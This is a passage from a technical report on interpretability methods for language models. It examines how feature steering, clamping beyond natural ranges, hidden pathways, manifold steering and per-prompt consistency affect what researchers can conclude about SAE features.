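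When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again as they increased the steering strength, which seemed to show the effect reversing. They read the outputs and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had scored as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction greatly reduced the early peak.

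They rightly treat this as a failure of measurement, but the outputs also changed as strength rose, with gloomy words appearing first and evil ones only later. The simplified model could produce this sequence with a single fixed effect if the gloomy words had a moderately high M and the evil words a higher one, because the gloomy words would then peak first. The sequence could also occur if the proportions of the logit changes shifted with strength. The presence scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

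### The useful range of strengths

Steering a model with a feature requires a strength at which the concept appears and the text still makes sense. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) was an early systematic search for such a strength. It tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

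Steering features between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased it by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised a score for gender bias by 10% and one for age bias by 13%. The features' input labels were therefore an unreliable guide to which answers would change. A comparison between −5 and 5 also combines the effects of pushing a feature down and pushing it up, so it doesn't show whether both contributed.

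*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) argues that a good MMLU score shows only that steering hasn't damaged the model. A feature that does nothing would pass this test at any strength. Anthropic's range of −5 to 5 is therefore an estimate of where steering is fairly safe, and a feature might start to work only outside it.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) measured the trade-off between expressing a feature and answering well. He tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. He added the feature's direction at a range of strengths and had the model answer 50 varied instructions. A second language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and fluency.

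At low strengths, the model behaved as it did without steering. Over a narrow range of higher strengths, it began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At still higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best compromise was a strength of about half the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, or about twice the feature's highest activation in its training data. Even there, the average ratings were only about 0.75 for including the tower, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency.

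In a larger test with 400 instructions, Louapre compared steering at this strength with telling the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. He combined the three ratings into their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The steered model scored 0.44, and the unsteered model given the instruction scored 1.67.

These averages hide large differences between prompts. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model claim to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the Eiffel Tower. No single strength worked well for both questions. A curve averaged over many prompts can look gradual even if each prompt has its own sharp threshold, and the range of strengths that looks useful on that curve may not match the useful range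 for any individual prompt.

As steering strength rises, the model first writes about a tower and then collapses into repeating a letter. The collapse may be the same effect grown too strong to produce a word, rather than a different kind of effect. Llama's tokeniser splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so the repeated letter may be the first piece of that word. Steering at every position might keep promoting "E" and prevent the model from moving on to "iff". Louapre scored the text and not the logits, so his measurements don't show whether this happens.

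Louapre's study does suggest that the later layers matter here. He reproduces the feature's logit-lens list from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features. The list, which leaves those layers out, includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage" but nothing obviously connected with Paris or towers. The mentions of the Eiffel Tower must therefore come mostly from how the later layers respond to the edit, and that response need not stay proportional to strength, for the reasons given in the previous section.

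### When a stronger push produces a different word

Ronge and colleagues looked for irregularities of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They call their method clamping, but according to their list of settings, the steering coefficient multiplies the feature's vector directly, so it is a steering strength as this report uses the term. Useful strengths varied widely between features. On the prompt "My favorite drink is", one coffee feature changed the answer from a margarita to coffee at a strength of 2. A feature for sadness worked at 10 and one for phrases like "would have" at 15, while some coffee features had no noticeable effect below 10.

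Another coffee feature, for the drink's health effects, produced a stranger sequence on the same prompt. At a strength of 5, the model gave coffee as its favourite drink. At 6, it gave "a simple cup of hot tea" and mentioned coffee only afterwards. At 8, the answer still began with tea, and the grammar was starting to break down.

A tennis feature also took a detour. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. At a strength of 1 it chose soccer, and only at 2 did it choose tennis. Ronge and colleagues consider this unexpected, and for someone relying on the feature's label it is. But a completely fixed effect on the logits can produce it. Suppose the feature adds nothing to the logit of "baseball", 1.5 per unit of strength to "soccer" and 3 per unit to "tennis":

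| Strength | Logit of baseball | Logit of soccer | Logit of tennis | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | baseball |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | soccer |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | tennis |

At low steering strengths, soccer is the more likely output because it starts well ahead of tennis. Tennis overtakes it at higher strengths because it gains faster. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a switch from soccer to tennis is not by itself evidence that the feature's effect has changed in kind. The label "promotes tennis, and other sports to a lesser degree" would be correct at every strength.

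The switch from coffee to tea is harder to explain in this way. "Coffee" was already ahead at a strength of 5, so "tea" could overtake it only if the feature raised the logit of "tea" faster, which would be odd for a coffee feature. The switch is therefore a better candidate for a real change in kind. But Ronge and colleagues report only one sampled answer at each strength, and a small shift in probabilities can change which word a model samples. The logits of "coffee" and "tea" at strengths of 5, 6 and 8 would show whether the feature had begun to raise "tea" more than "coffee".

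Increasing the strength can also make almost no difference. Ronge and colleagues steered with a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" and asked the model for an example of a bird. Without steering, it answered with a hummingbird. At strengths of 2, 5 and 10, it always chose the American robin, a bird that the label doesn't suggest, and only the details that followed changed. The logits may have kept changing, since the logit of the most likely word can rise a lot without changing the text.

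### Do a feature's natural low and high values mean different things?

Steering often pushes a feature beyond the values it normally reaches, but the feature's effect could also change in kind within its normal range. A feature might represent one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. An output label based only on high values would then miss part of what the feature normally does.

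Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for such a pattern in neurons, which they define as single coordinates of a layer's output. They ran models on texts labelled by category, such as news stories about sport or business. For each neuron and category, they recorded the average activation and how much the activations varied. In the neurons that responded most strongly to a category, activations for different categories often fell in different ranges with limited overlap. The ranges overlapped more in less responsive neurons.

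They also read texts from different parts of a band. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B was associated with science and technology news. Near the middle of its band, the stories were about microprocessors. Near the top, they were about the business side of technology, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Near the bottom, they included a story about genetically altered "marathon" runners. These examples show which texts produce different activation levels, not how those levels affect the model's output.

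To test how the neurons affect output, Haider and colleagues tried to make the model fail on one category while leaving the others intact. They compared two edits to the same neurons at the second-to-last layer. The first edit set the neurons to zero on every text. The second set a neuron to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target category. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on AG News, which has four kinds of news story, and DBPedia, which has 14 kinds of encyclopedia article.

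| Model and dataset | Target category, always zero | Target category, zero within band | Other categories, always zero | Other categories, zero within band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Both edits were about equally effective against the target category, but the band-limited edit did less harm to the other categories and to general language modelling. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. For Llama on AG News, it rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with the full edit and to 8.0 with the band-limited edit.

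Haider and colleagues also compared full and band-limited ablation using SAE features on DBPedia. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, they ablated 81 features per category. Full ablation lowered accuracy on the other categories by 16.9 points and raised perplexity by 9.5, while band-limited ablation lowered accuracy by 14.0 points and raised perplexity by 1.0. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, accuracy on the other categories fell by 17.5 points with full ablation and 9.8 points with band-limited ablation.

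These results support the idea that the level of activation carries information, but they are weaker evidence that different levels have different effects on the output. The band-limited edit leaves some activations untouched, so it would probably do less damage even if the bands had no special meaning. The bands also overlap considerably in Llama, where the band-limited edit still lowered scores on the other news categories by 48 points. Both edits set values to zero, so they test whether a model needs the activations in a band, not what those activations promote.

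A feature whose effect only changes in size could produce the same pattern. For example, a feature might always raise the logits of business words in proportion to its activation. If technology stories activated it weakly and financial news activated it strongly, its activations would form two separate bands, but it would have the same kind of effect in both. An experimenter could test whether low and high values have different kinds of effect by setting the feature to a typical value from each band on the same prompt. They would subtract the logits obtained with the feature at zero and check whether the two sets of changes differ only in size.

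## Clamping a feature beyond its natural range

Researchers who want a visible effect often set a feature to values it never takes on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural activation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites circuit experiments at Anthropic that multiplied feature values by up to 15. The first multiple is relative to the feature's maximum and the second to its current value, so ten times the maximum is always outside the natural range, while 15 times a weak activation may still be inside it.

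How much the output reveals about the feature after such an edit depends on what has become unusual about the model's internal state.

### Three ways to be off-distribution

An edited state can be off-distribution because the feature's own value is too high, because the value is ordinary but doesn't fit the rest of the state, or because the whole vector has an abnormal length.

An excessive clamped value is the easiest to detect. The experimenter compares it with the highest value the feature reached on a large sample of text.

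Keeping every feature within its natural range doesn't guarantee a natural state, because the values may never occur together. This kind of mismatch is harder to notice than a value outside the range. If someone clamps the bridge feature to its natural maximum while the model reads a recipe, that value and the rest of the state each occur naturally, but perhaps never together. Grant and colleagues give a geometric version in which the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, which is outside the disc even though both coordinates are ordinary. They prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

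When a large αd makes the residual stream vector longer, normalisation shrinks everything else in it. But an edit can change the vector a lot and still leave its length fairly normal. Louapre's best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was about half the vector's typical length. If d is perpendicular to h, an edit of that size makes the vector only 12% longer but reduces its cosine similarity to the original to 0.89.

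Some researchers check both the length and direction of edited vectors. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited vectors in Gemma 3 were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, with cosine similarities above 0.99. For 90% of pairs of natural vectors at the same positions, the length ratio was between 0.90 and 1.11 and the cosine similarity was at least about 0.997. The edits were therefore about as large as natural variation. A feature could still be active in the wrong context, because one mismatched feature may hardly change the vector's length or overall direction.

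### Very strong steering makes the prompt irrelevant

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out what happens to a transformer as the steering strength α grows without limit. Their formula for the steered logits is U · Norm(h + αd + R(α)), where R(α) is the later layers' contribution. As α increases, αd grows in proportion to it while h stays fixed. R(α) stays bounded because normalisation limits the size of each block's input, which in turn limits the size of its output.

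Normalisation ignores a vector's length, so dividing the whole sum by α makes no difference to the logits. The sum becomes

d + (h + R(α)) / α

The fraction shrinks towards zero as α grows, which leaves

logits(α) → U · Norm(d)

For large negative strengths, −d replaces d. The prompt can influence the logits only through h and R, and neither appears in the limit, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt. This applies only at positions where the experimenter adds d. At other positions, no αd term dominates the rest, so the prompt still matters.

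How quickly the prompt loses its influence as the steering strength α rises depends on the length of h + R. If h + R has length L and is perpendicular to d, which has length 1, the cosine similarity between the final vector and d is 0.45 when α is L/2, 0.71 at L, 0.95 at 3L and 0.995 at 10L. Moderate steering is therefore far from the limit of 1, but raising the strength further brings the similarity close to it.

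U · Norm(d) is also the logit lens applied to d. At a high enough strength, the tokens in the output therefore have to match the feature's top tokens computed from the weights, as they would for a random direction. A researcher who finds this match has not shown that two independent methods agree.

Near this limit, the same tokens come top on every prompt, so the output can look like a very clear label. Researchers would normally take such consistency as evidence of a stable effect. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for a medical direction included "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients". We can learn something about the directions from these words, but much less about what the directions normally do. On ordinary text, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the prompt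 and on how later layers respond, and extreme strength overwhelms both influences.

If someone steered the Eiffel Tower feature far beyond the strengths that Louapre used, the model should end up predicting roughly the words on the feature's logit-lens list, such as "lump" and "stalk", on every prompt. A label based on those words would not mention the tower.

Between the natural range and the limit, the prompt still affects the output, but the later layers have to process states that they didn't encounter in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this as a gradual loss of "validity", assuming that the rest of the network decodes a state less reliably the further it lies from the natural ones. This assumption describes a general decline in quality. The output might instead stay coherent and confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason, which would be more troublesome.

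### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues first measured how far common interventions move a model's states from the natural ones. They tested three methods on models from the Llama family:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to the residual stream;
- replacing the residual stream vector with an SAE's reconstruction of it;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a change of coordinates that isolates a chosen variable, and then swaps that part of the vector with the same part from another prompt.

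They compared the edited and natural vectors using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural vectors. In the SAE case, no feature had been changed, so the reconstruction error alone moved the vectors. Adding the error back, as Templeton and colleagues did, removes this source of divergence.

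These measurements show that divergence is common, but not that it is harmful. If a layer's weights W map a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change has no effect on that layer, however unnatural h + v may be. Later layers might also use only the sign of some quantity, in which case changing it from 3 to 1 could create a combination that never occurs naturally and still leave the output unchanged. Grant and colleagues consider such divergence harmless to claims about the output. It can still mislead someone studying the intermediate steps, since an intermediate layer may respond to the change before a later layer removes it.

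The example of the harmful case is a small constructed circuit that takes four numbers and passes them to three units. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The circuit answers A if the units' total is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, a researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

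| State | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit works in both cases, but in case 1 the answer changes only because of unit 3, whose input is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Unit 3 is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the vector captures how the circuit detects A, although no natural A state uses unit 3. In case 2, the same vector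 changes the answer through unit 1, which the circuit uses for one of the natural A states.

A stronger edit makes the problem worse. If the researcher adds three times the vector to the case 1 state, the units output 0.25, 1 and 3.5. The two ordinary units are now active, but unit 3 supplies about three quarters of the total. The answer is still A, and the much larger margin makes the label look better supported.

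Moving the edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states removes the change in both cases, because that average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) each time and the circuit answers B there. Grant and colleagues take the removal in case 1 as evidence that divergence caused the change. But the effect in case 2 ran through an ordinary unit, so this test does not distinguish the two cases. No input produces the average state either. Checking which units become active, which Grant and colleagues also suggest, does distinguish them.

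### Dormant changes

An edit can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a number c that the context supplies. The scores are now

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The highest score determines the answer, and a tie between A and B goes to A. After the edit, the case 1 state gives A and B a score of 0.25 each, so the answer is A as long as C's score stays lower.

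| Context value c | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | A |
| 1.0 | B | C |
| 1.5 | C | C |

Without the edit, C wins only when c is above 1.25. The edit lowers this threshold to 0.75 because unit 3 also feeds into the score for C. A researcher who tested only contexts with low values of c would find that the edit reliably turns B into A and would miss its effect on C. Grant and colleagues call such a hidden effect a dormant behavioural change. Ruling one out would require testing every context, which is impossible for a language model, so they recommend testing a varied set and reporting how far the edit moves the activations.

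The circuit proves that hidden pathways are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common in language models. Grant and colleagues found some evidence that divergence is harmful in practice. They trained small networks on synthetic data and used DAS to find the directions that controlled the networks' answers. Across 30 training runs, the solutions that produced more divergence were less accurate on classes outside their training data, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they added a small penalty for moving away from natural states, which reduced divergence without making DAS less accurate. They caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

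### What an off-distribution test can establish

In defense of strong clamping, the edit did cause the model to identify itself as a bridge. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they ran their steering experiments to establish that features have the causal effects they expected, and the experiments do show what effects the feature's direction can have. If the aim is to control the model, it may not matter which units carry the effect.

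Grant and colleagues agree that the harm from clamping a feature beyond its natural range depends on the claim being made. "Clamping this feature to ten times its maximum makes Claude talk about the bridge" is safe because it describes the experiment. "Later layers can turn this direction into text about the bridge" is also reasonable, provided that random directions of the same size don't have a similar effect. The experiment doesn't establish that "this feature makes Claude more likely to mention the bridge when it reads ordinary text", because that claim concerns feature values and combinations that weren't tested. It could be false if the clamped feature acted through a hidden pathway.

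Controls can rule out some alternative explanations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, edits at two adjacent token positions moved the activations about equally far from their original values but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is a poor explanation of the results. This kind of control can't exclude a hidden pathway at the position that mattered, but the edits were small, which makes one less likely.

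Even when an intervention produces a natural state, it may not have found the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can combine a direction that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output with a dormant one that affects the output but doesn't normally vary. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions the output ignores isn't inherently misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar problem can arise without a dormant direction. It requires only one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, even if the model never connects them. An intervention can connect them by using differences along the first to push the state along the second. The resulting state may be one that occurs naturally in the model, but not on these prompts.

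In one test, Sutter and colleagues learned an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B that could make the model behave as if it had not carried the one in two-digit addition, so that 27 + 64 came out as 81. They then removed the two dimensions that the intervention used. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after they removed random dimensions. The model evidently relied little on those two dimensions to add, although other components may have compensated for the loss. They suggest that an SAE could merge two unconnected directions into one feature in the same way, but they didn't test this.

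### Steering along the natural states

If steering in a straight line takes a model into unnatural states, one remedy is to steer along a path through natural ones. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this with concepts that have a known order. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. They then fitted a smooth curve, which they call the activation manifold, through these averages.

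To steer from Monday to Thursday, they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between the two days' averages. Manifold steering takes these points from the curve, while linear steering takes them from the straight line between the averages, which amounts to adding a growing multiple of "Thursday minus Monday". If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the middle of that line would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. Each coordinate there would lie between its Monday and Thursday values, but the state as a whole would be far from every day.

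The outputs fit this picture. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast for months, letters and ages.

They also scored how natural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's output probabilities without intervention and measuring how far the steered outputs were from it, so a lower score is more natural. By this measure, manifold steering was about 2.8 times better than linear steering on average.

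*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a different team, did not reproduce this advantage. It used the same four tasks and the same layer, but the instruction-tuned version of the model. The two studies use different scales, so scores are comparable only within each study.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues, straight line | Wurgaft and colleagues, curve | Oozeer and colleagues, straight line | Oozeer and colleagues, curve |
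|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 |

Part of the reason may be that neither path steered weekdays very effectively in the second study. The target day was the model's most likely answer at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs, and a path that hardly changes the output can't make it very unnatural. This doesn't explain the results for months and ages, where both paths always reached the target and the curve still did slightly worse. The size of the benefit evidently depends on details of the set-up.

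Oozeer and colleagues also learned a path from differences in the model's outputs, without labelled averages or a known order. For weekdays, this path was about 12 times more natural than either alternative, but for letters and ages it was less natural than both. The comparison is uneven because this method replaced the entire activation vector, while the other two changed only a 64-dimensional part of it.

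The best evidence that the curve matters comes from working backward from outputs to activations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without constraining the search to stay near the curve. The activations they found still tended to follow it. For weekdays, the curve fit with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the curve's fit was weaker, at 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the line.

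The method also worked on surfaces. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a grid and gave the model a long random walk across it. Steering along the fitted surface could change the predicted position vertically while leaving the horizontal position almost unchanged. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred frames and then a jump.

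For concepts like these, a single direction can't have one output label that holds over the whole path. The direction from Monday towards Tuesday differs from the direction from Thursday towards Friday, and pushing further along the first doesn't lead to Wednesday, because the path curves. Manifold steering needs a known ordering of this kind and labelled examples, but most SAE features have no such known ordering. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only next-step predictions in which the concept itself was the answer, and they leave concepts such as refusal and flattery to later work.

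## How the effect depends on the prompt

Even an intervention that keeps a feature within its natural range can have different effects on different prompts, because later layers process the edit together with everything else in the residual stream. An average over prompts doesn't show how much the effect varies, so an experimenter has to compare the effects on individual prompts.

### Measuring consistency

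The experimenter makes the same intervention on n prompts and records the change in every token's logit. The result for each prompt is a long vector with one entry per token. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector v_i, which keeps the proportions of the change and discards its size. The mean pairwise cosine, C, is the average similarity between the unit vectors of two different prompts:

C = Σ v_i · v_j / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

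Hoang and colleagues, who use this score, also give a quicker formula. If S is the sum of the n unit vectors, then

C = (|S|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Three small cases show how it behaves:

| Effects | n | \|S\|² | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| All perpendicular to each other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two along u and two along −u | 4 | 0 | −1/3 |

In the last case, two of the six pairs agree and four are exactly opposed, so the average is (2 − 4)/6. The effects are still quite orderly, since they all lie on one line. You therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a feature's effects cancel, cluster around a few directions or scatter over many.

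The score ignores size, so a feature can score 1 even if its effect is a thousand times larger on one prompt than on another. It also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a feature with a usable label can score low. Suppose a feature in Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, raises the same ten logits by 2 on every prompt and moves each of the others up or down at random by about 0.02. The ten tokens contribute 40 to the squared length of the effect, and the rest contribute about 102. The cosine between two prompts is then about 40/142, or 0.28, although the feature promotes the same ten tokens most on both. Weighting each token by its probability would reduce this problem.

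### Prompts on which steering backfires

Some earlier evidence about consistency came from steering vectors built to control a behaviour, not from SAE features. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, where only one answer matched a behaviour such as flattering the user. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers. They added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the difference between the two answers' logits on each prompt.

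On average, a working vector should widen the gap in favour of the matching answer as its strength increases. But every behaviour had some prompts on which the gap moved the other way, and in several datasets these were almost half of the prompts.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found reversals on about a third of prompts across 36 such datasets, ranging from 3% to 50%. They tested only Llama-2-7b-Chat but built the vectors in seven ways. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly better than the others. Yet vectors built in different ways from the same questions had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so nearly perpendicular directions could have about the same average effect.

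A reversal can occur even when the vector's effect on the output is the same on every prompt. Suppose a vector raises the logit of "B" by 1 on every prompt and does nothing else. The gap widens by 1 when B is the matching answer and narrows by 1 when A is. Because the datasets assign the letters at random, the vector would appear to have the reverse effect on half of the prompts, even though its mean pairwise cosine was exactly 1.

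Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. Steering worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No", even though they had balanced the examples used to build the vectors. The favoured letter differed between datasets. These biases accounted for much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. So a reversal shows that the vector's label was wrong on that prompt, but a single gap between two answers isn't enough to tell whether the effect on the logits also changed.

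Braun and colleagues could partly explain which behaviours could be steered reliably. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two kinds of answer cleanly. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single linear direction is too restrictive to represent many behaviours. An SAE might avoid this difficulty because it finds its directions in the activations instead of starting from a behaviour that a person has named. Its features could therefore have more consistent effects than these vectors.

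### Removing the same feature on many prompts

Hoang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Gemma-2-2B. They used three kinds of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), all placed after layer 12 and each with about 65,000 features. They compared features tied to facts with features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

The fact features came from prompts like "The city of Paris is located in the country of". A learned mask selected the features that had to be swapped to make the model answer with Tokyo's country instead of France, without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

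The operation features came from four tasks. In the copying task, the prompt consisted of random words in which one sequence appeared twice, and the model had to give the word that followed the sequence the first time. The other three tasks were to find the label the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words, to complete a rule about made-up categories, and to translate a word after a few examples. Hoang and colleagues kept the features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of the examples and were also active across nearly all prompt templates.

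As groups, the operation features clearly affected the model's accuracy. Setting the TopK SAE's nine features for the labelling task to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while doing the same to nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Zeroing the selected features reduced accuracy more than zeroing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, with drops of between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points.

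To study consistency, they then removed one feature at a time on up to 64 prompts where it was active. They counted a feature as having a single direction if C was at least 0.80. Otherwise, they tested for two opposite directions, then several separate ones, then low-dimensional structure, in which a few directions together account for most of the variation. The table shows the results for features with at least eight usable prompts.

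| Result | Operations, all SAEs | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite or several separate directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Low-dimensional structure | 3 | 1,078 (14%) | 424 (36%) | 530 (30%) |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No definable geometry | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

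Only 25 of the 10,632 fact features had a single direction. Many more had low-dimensional structure, which could be described by a few lists of tokens and some account of when each list applies. As a possible explanation, Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France could favour other countries, such as Japan, after one phrasing and another language, such as Spanish, after a different phrasing.

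The prompts in each task were very similar (all the fact prompts were about cities, for example), which should have made a consistent effect easier to find. It is therefore striking that so few effects had a single direction, though the table exaggerates this in some respects.

The largest category for operations, "no definable geometry", contains features whose effects passed none of the tests and didn't meet the criteria for being diffuse, so these features may or may not be unstable. The cut-off for a single direction is also strict. A feature with C = 0.75 would miss it, even though one list of tokens would describe most of what the feature does. The counts don't show how many features narrowly missed the cut-off.

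Another concern is that the analysis discarded only effects that were practically zero and gave all the others equal weight, however small. Hoang and colleagues validated their calculations with the model running in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If they also used it for the main runs, rounding errors could make a feature with hardly any effect look diffuse.

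The total of 239 adds up separate lists for four tasks and three SAEs, so a feature that recurs across tasks counts more than once. The translation task, which supplied 57 of the entries, also depends on vocabulary that the model learned in training, so Hoang and colleagues treat it as a hybrid of operation and fact. Without it, 182 entries remain, of which 127 had no definable geometry, 49 were diffuse and three had a single direction.

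All these results come from one layer of one model, and from removal alone.

### A fixed function without a fixed direction

A copying feature can do its job reliably without having a single output direction. It must help raise the logit of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". If it raises only the right word each time, these two effects are perpendicular, and C is zero for any set of prompts with different answers. Averaging the logit changes over many such prompts would produce a long list of unrelated words, each promoted slightly.

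The feature's direction is the same on both prompts, so the word must come from elsewhere in the model. The gated neurons described earlier, with output φ(g)·u, could combine the feature with information about the word. Suppose a later layer has one such neuron per word, and the feature raises g in all of them. Suppose also that attention has given the current position information about which word to copy, so u is large for that word's neuron and zero for the rest. Turning up the feature then makes "apple" or "car" more likely, depending on the prompt. This circuit is simplified, and real ones are probably messier.

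Hoang and colleagues propose the changing target as an explanation, and it is consistent with their results. They showed that the model needs whole groups of features for the tasks, but not that each feature promotes the correct word. A feature could also contribute by suppressing wrong answers or by marking that an answer is due. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could record how much each removal lowers the logit of the correct word on each prompt. A consistent drop would support the copying account even if the full vectors of logit changes had little in common.

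Features that control the model's confidence have the same property for a different reason. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found some that lie largely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The tokens these features promote most are typically ones that were rare in training, so the logit lens gives no useful label.

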